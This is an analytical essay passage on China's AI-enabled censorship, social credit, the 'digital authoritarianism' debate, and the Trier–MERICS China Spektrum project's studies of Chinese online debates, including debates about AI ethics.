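The pandemic put both kinds of system under pressure. The health codes that people showed on their phones at first ran into "data islands" because regions set their own standards. According to MERICS, authorities and companies then quickly learned how to connect these islands. This is the best evidence for Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg's warning that separate systems might not stay separate, because barriers to sharing data mattered much less once the leadership had an urgent goal.

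Blacklists also changed quickly. Several cities added people who had evaded quarantine or hidden their travel history, and some listed people merely for not wearing a mask. Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. Chinese media criticised several of these decisions as arbitrary. At the same time, the government became more lenient with debtors by giving them a grace period.

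### AI as a censor

In 2019 the argument that AI would strengthen control rested largely on evidence from Xinjiang, but there is much more evidence now. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, conclude that AI carries out much of the online censorship in China. Automated systems scan posts, flag possible violations and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their own platforms. This requirement creates demand for the tools, so the state does not have to subsidise them.

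AI models are also censored, an issue that hardly came up in 2019. Under a national standard from 2025, providers of generative AI must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must pass. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found that the censorship covers images as well as text.

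Police, courts and prisons use AI too. The government is pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to draft paperwork. It is also developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, explicitly to monitor communication in those languages. Companies have little commercial reason to build these models, so the state provides the resources.

Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. These are good evidence of what officials buy and what firms offer, but weak evidence of how well the products work. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the report, but readers can check much of this material themselves.

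Ryan and colleagues also found, in their review of more than 100 job advertisements, that platforms still hire people for the cultural and political judgement that software lacks. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) attributes this to the "authoritarian data problem". Censorship models are trained on examples of dissent, but the harder a state represses dissent, the fewer examples people produce, and the more they switch to puns and code words missing from the training data. Posts from foreign platforms help only a little, because people there write about Chinese politics differently.

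His main example shows that the system is powerful but takes time to respond. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user then reported that a private joke about immortality had never reached a colleague, and a second user got the same result with the same phrase. Two users' reports are thin evidence, but they fit the pattern in which a new subject gets through for a while and automatic filters can then block it, even in private messages.

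Law overstates his case when he writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". Language models can often recognise a familiar idea in new words, and Ryan and colleagues expect censorship to need fewer human reviewers. His argument about cost is stronger. One Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on "stability maintenance" at about 1,330 billion yuan in 2019, more than its official military budget, and nobody has shown that AI has reduced this sum significantly. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI makes censorship faster and extends it to more material, but not that it makes people more loyal or control much cheaper.

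### The dispute over "digital authoritarianism"

Writers often call this combination of technology and repression "digital authoritarianism". The 2019 study does not use the term in its main text, but its warnings about China's "surveillance state" and the threat to European values reflect the same thinking. Critics object that using the term confuses the party's ambitions with what it has achieved.

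The China scholar Rogier Creemers argues that social credit became the standard example of an "Orwellian" China even though the reality had always been "more prosaic". Brussee, in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, calls it fragmented, local and aimed mostly at businesses. In another essay for MERICS, he collects claims from European parliamentary debates and online commentaries, including one that people whose score falls to 950 must undergo re-education. The Leiden dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* supports these critics, finding that the party's technological vision for social credit often clashed with how officials carried it out.

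Zeng objects that China's AI policy is primarily economic, since growth is an important source of the party's legitimacy. He also finds less resistance to mass surveillance in China than in the West, and says that people who worry about privacy tend to blame companies rather than the government. His economic argument is compatible with the 2019 study, which lists growth as one of the strategy's three aims. His claim about public opinion is harder to accept as it stands, because people who hide their opposition to the party in surveys may well do the same when asked about surveillance.

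Defenders of the term can reply that the critics have refuted only one example. Brussee calls the growing surveillance apparatus a real cause for concern, and Creemers says social credit is not the most dangerous of China's technology projects, which implies that others are worse. Ryan and colleagues add that democracies also use harmful algorithms, but that the harm there usually comes from neglect or weak oversight, while in China it is by design.

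Intent doesn't prove success, so the critics are right to ask for evidence on each system. They are clearly right about social credit. The term fits police surveillance and censorship much better, because the state openly uses these systems to suppress dissent and has continued to expand them. The myth of the citizen score did practical harm by drawing European attention away from existing cameras and police databases to a scheme that hardly existed.

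## Following Chinese debates from Trier, including the debate on AI

The 2019 study advised Europeans to follow online debates among Chinese experts. Since moving to the University of Trier, Shi-Kupfer has often done so herself, mostly through China Spektrum, a joint project of Trier's China Institute and MERICS. The team published short reports on current disputes rather than one large study. They still examined how much disagreement survives censorship, but no longer surveyed internet users or sorted them into clusters. During this period, Shi-Kupfer also wrote *Digit@l China* (2023), a book in German whose subtitle translates as "surveillance dictatorship and technological avant-garde".

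### How China Spektrum worked

China Spektrum ran from January 2022 to December 2023 and again from April 2024 to December 2025. Shi-Kupfer was its managing editor and Wutao Wen its project manager, according to the University of Trier's *China Spectrum* page, while Katja Drinhausen led the work at MERICS. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democratic Party, funded the project. The reports appeared in German at first and later in English.

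MERICS explained in *Debates beyond the party line* that the team read posts on Weibo and the question-and-answer platform Zhihu, as well as academic articles, media reports and government documents. This work didn't require travel to China, which was an advantage because the Chinese government had put MERICS on a sanctions list in March 2021 in retaliation for EU sanctions over Xinjiang.

New laws also threatened the supply of information. MERICS warned in *Parteistaatliche Ambitionen treffen auf politische und soziale Herausforderungen* (2023) that the anti-espionage law, widened in July 2023, is vague enough to expose researchers to accusations of spying. A revised state secrets law followed in May 2024. In *China's fragile online spaces for debate*, which Shi-Kupfer co-wrote, Drinhausen, Wen and colleagues (2025) feared that the law would deter people from sharing even plain facts online.

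The team's methods for choosing and analysing debates varied. To study reactions to American restrictions on TikTok, the team searched Zhihu for "TikTok" and "USA", picked two threads and coded 225 contributions. MERICS's *China Spektrum Reader* (2023) reports that a quarter of the reactions were unbothered, often because China blocks foreign platforms too, and only 10 percent were nationalist. For a debate on Xi's Global Security Initiative, the team read 25 articles and statements by academics, mostly from state media and state institutes. Most praised the initiative.

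The 2017 study applied one rule to all four of its debates, so readers can compare them. A year later MERICS looked at online opinion again, this time on North Korea and on China's Belt and Road investment programme. MERICS's *The Party does not yet rule over everything* puts the share of liberal voices on Weibo at around 30 percent in 2016 and zero in 2017. The topics differed, which may explain part of the drop, but the figures at least suggest a trend. China Spektrum changed the platform, the sample and the categories from one debate to the next, so its percentages don't show a trend.

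Close reading is better than a survey at finding out why people hold a view. A survey can count the supporters of a lockdown, but it will rarely show that opponents think those supporters are rich. The team could also publish within weeks or months of an event. But its stated aim was to make the "still diverse" range of Chinese opinion visible, so the debates it chose, like those chosen in 2017, probably make disagreement look more common than it is.

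### The end of zero-Covid

Until mid-2022, Chinese party media presented the government's zero-Covid policy as proof that the Chinese system was superior. By November, health experts in the same media were talking about a "corona cold". In December the government suddenly dropped the policy after three years of lockdowns and mass testing, and a wave of infections overwhelmed hospitals and crematoria.

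The team chose the most-answered Zhihu question on the reopening, which was whether the people who had kept calling for coexistence with the virus now regretted it. By January 17, 2023, it had almost 6,000 answers, 1,052 of which had received likes. The team analysed the most-liked fifth of those 1,052, or about 210 answers.

Most of these users took no clear side. The rest split into supporters of zero-Covid and "coexisters", and some on each side called the other selfish. One supporter of zero-Covid attacked coexisters who neglected their families to go out and celebrate. A coexister replied that such critics had secure jobs or money, while most of China's poor were struggling to get by. In about 27 percent of the answers, users described the old policy as no longer sustainable, and one user compared it to pushing a boulder up a steep slope.

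Criticism of the authorities was mostly about details. Some 12 percent objected to how the government had reopened the country. For instance, one user asked why officials had changed the definition of a Covid death if reopening was the right decision. Only 3.3 percent, or seven answers, criticised the government directly. Hardly anyone mentioned the "foreign forces" that state media often blame.

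MERICS concluded that the reversal had left the party without an official story, giving people unusual room to argue. The team also saw a society divided by income and job security, with no institutions for settling such conflicts openly. The evidence for the division is good, because users described their own circumstances at length. But asking whether one camp regrets its position yet will attract arguments, and likes probably favour the sharpest answers.

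The seven direct criticisms are harder to interpret because, as in 2017, the analysis covers only what was still online. The extra room to argue didn't last, and by June 2023 MERICS reported that censors were frequently deleting posts about poverty and the effects of zero-Covid, and that censorship was preventing a wider reckoning with the pandemic in the media and in research.

### Debates under geopolitical pressure

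In November 2025, shortly before the project ended, the team published the MERICS paper *China's domestic debates under the shadow of geopolitics*. The first debate it covers is about "involution", a word young Chinese adopted around 2020 to mock exhausting competition for meagre rewards. Since July 2024, party leaders have used it to describe price wars and overproduction in industries such as electric cars and solar panels.

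Experts disagreed about whether to restrain companies or local governments. The party-run newspaper Economic Daily called for the authorities to punish every case of disorderly price-cutting. Liu Yuanchun, an economist in Shanghai, pointed to the codes of fair competition that the Roosevelt administration introduced in the 1930s. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, argued instead that the "real involution" was the conduct of local governments. Huang Shaoqing also blamed them for bringing too many firms into favoured industries. He proposed funding local governments through property tax and having the central government review all administrative approvals. The researchers point out that this much centralisation fits poorly with his trust in markets.

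These are substantial disagreements, but the party had set the topic, and the experts were arguing about how to reach a goal the leadership had already announced. The researchers think the official campaign gave experts more space. In the party's classification of disputes, this was probably an academic question.

It was evidently riskier for economists to say how bad the economy was than to propose a cure for price wars. In December 2024, speeches by Gao Shanwen and Fu Peng, chief economists at two securities firms, spread quickly because of their remarks on the bleak job market. Drinhausen and colleagues report that censors erased the speeches almost as fast as people forwarded them. The authorities also investigated Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, over critical remarks in private WeChat groups.

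Censors also limited debate among law professors and other academics about the state's plan for a single online ID. They removed articles by professors at two leading universities who warned that it would centralise data on people's behaviour and might later become compulsory. Drinhausen and colleagues infer from such cases that censorship indicates the leadership's main policy problems. This is plausible for the economy, where deletions coincided with weak data and new support measures. But trivial remarks are censored too. Before a military parade in September 2025, a Weibo user joked that women in the Chinese army wear makeup while men don't, and the platform suspended the account for seven days for "spreading hatred".

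The second debate in the November report is about cultural exports, such as the Labubu toy and the cheap shopping site Temu. Users were proud of these successes and thought that companies promoted China better than stiff official propaganda did. Many comments on Temu were hostile, because users thought its cheap goods ruined the reputation of Chinese products. MERICS writes that commentators "agree" on the value of market-driven creativity. However, the endnotes cite only six posts for the whole debate, and five date from 2024, before Labubu's 2025 boom and Donald Trump's return to office, which the researchers treat as the background. The posts are good examples of some opinions, but they are not enough to show that commentators agree.

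The third part counts headlines on Toutiao, China's largest news aggregator. Among the ten foreign countries and territories that its top headlines mentioned most, the United States' share rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 42.7 percent in 2025. The tone was mostly hostile, with headlines about uncontrolled fires, a sleeping Joe Biden and allies attacking Trump over tariffs. The researchers describe this as an intentional story of American decline, which makes China look like the calm successor.

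The examples are clearly hostile in tone, but the increase is less certain. The 2024 figure covers late July to December 1, and the 2025 figure covers January to mid-August. The second period included Trump taking office and starting a trade war, so American news would probably have taken up more space under any editor. Headlines also don't show what readers believe, whereas the 2017 study at least analysed what users wrote.

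The coding had also changed. For the 2024 headlines, the team used OpenAI's software to identify countries and classify the tone, then checked the results by hand. Each headline's tone was applied to every country it mentioned, so a report of a Ukrainian attack on Russia counted as equally negative for both countries.

### How Chinese users discuss the dangers of AI

Shi-Kupfer began studying Chinese debates on AI before China Spektrum started. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) analysed 395 articles from public WeChat accounts and 372 posts from Zhihu, all from before 2021. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" and coded who the writers were, what the writers feared and what they recommended.

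| | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of authors | Researchers (47.1%) | General public (65.3%) |
| Saw mainly risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Saw mainly benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Privacy, as a share of concerns | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Jobs, as a share of concerns | 8% | 11.7% |
| Made any recommendation | 63.5% | 14.2% |
| Most common recommendation | Laws and standards (31.2%) | People should adapt (28.3%) |

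The scholars on WeChat wrote mostly about responsibility, privacy and bias, and often cited European and American guidelines. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the spread of automated decisions an ethical experiment on society. Zhihu users drew more on science fiction and wrote more about their own prospects. One argued in Marxist terms that capitalists would hold AI back, because people without wages can't buy anything. Another wasn't afraid of AI, since he thought civilisation would have to move from carbon to silicon to survive.

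Mao and Shi-Kupfer conclude that Zhihu users were especially worried about the future of humanity. Their figures hardly support this, because such fears made up 9.1 percent of the concerns on Zhihu and 10.3 percent on WeChat. The two platforms differ much more clearly over jobs and privacy. But the researchers seem to have coded one platform each, after a joint trial on 20 posts from each platform, so some of the differences may come from how each of them coded. People who write about "AI ethics" are also more likely than others to see problems.

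A China Spektrum analysis of 530 Weibo comments on ChatGPT from early 2023 found a more cheerful mood, with about 32 percent optimistic, 15 percent worried and 53 percent neutral. But MERICS also looked at deleted posts collected by the website FreeWeibo. About 22 percent of these criticised China's weakness in innovation, and 19 percent concerned politically sensitive questions to the chatbot, such as whether Xi is a dictator. Weibo had also removed some posts about unemployment and loneliness. The 15 percent is therefore probably too low, since the deleted posts included worries about AI. Looking at deleted posts is the project's most useful check on its own results, although MERICS concedes that nobody can determine the exact extent of the censorship.

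Companies are easier to criticise. In 2018 the AI firm Megvii published a video of a system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions, and Weibo users attacked it. The education ministry later announced that it would regulate AI in schools. On WeChat, most examples of biased AI came from abroad, and the Chinese ones concerned shopping platforms that charged different customers different prices. Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that the stricter rules for technology firms introduced in 2021 did not limit the government's use of AI.

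### Tao Dongfeng's essay

After China Spektrum ended, Shi-Kupfer returned to the subject in the newsletter Sinification, where she introduced Tao's *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age* to English readers. She writes that some Chinese entrepreneurs signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training advanced AI. She also writes that Zhihu users discuss AI turning against humans, which some of them describe as "salvation" from a morally degenerate society.

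Tao Dongfeng, a liberal professor of Chinese literature, shares this low opinion of human nature but fears a different outcome. He considers AI both a path to a new techno-totalitarianism and a tool of it. His most drastic example of biopolitics, or power over people's bodies and lives, is a tiny implanted chip that would secure absolute loyalty to a ruler without ideological education or threats of violence. No existing implant can do this, but the thought experiment illustrates the party's central problem, which is that loyalty is so hard to produce that it needs study sessions and online commentators.

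Shi-Kupfer asks how such an article could still be on the Chinese internet when she wrote. Perhaps the authorities wanted to see how people would react. She also calls Tao a master of "edge-ball", a table-tennis term for going right up to the limit of what is allowed without crossing it.

The first explanation is hard to test, and it would fit almost any critical text that censors leave alone. The second has more support. Tao refers mostly to foreign examples, including books on Nazism, so readers have to draw any comparison with China themselves. The 2021 WeChat authors also used mostly foreign cases when they wrote about harmful AI. Still, we can't infer from one surviving essay how many others were removed.

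Shi-Kupfer's latest project, Chinaratrack, analyses policy narratives across Chinese media channels. This broader coverage could correct one weakness of the Toutiao study, which covered a single app. MERICS has continued to follow Chinese debates without the joint project. In June 2026, its *China Debates* series included analyses of Russian propaganda on Chinese social media and of experts' calls for a unified national market.
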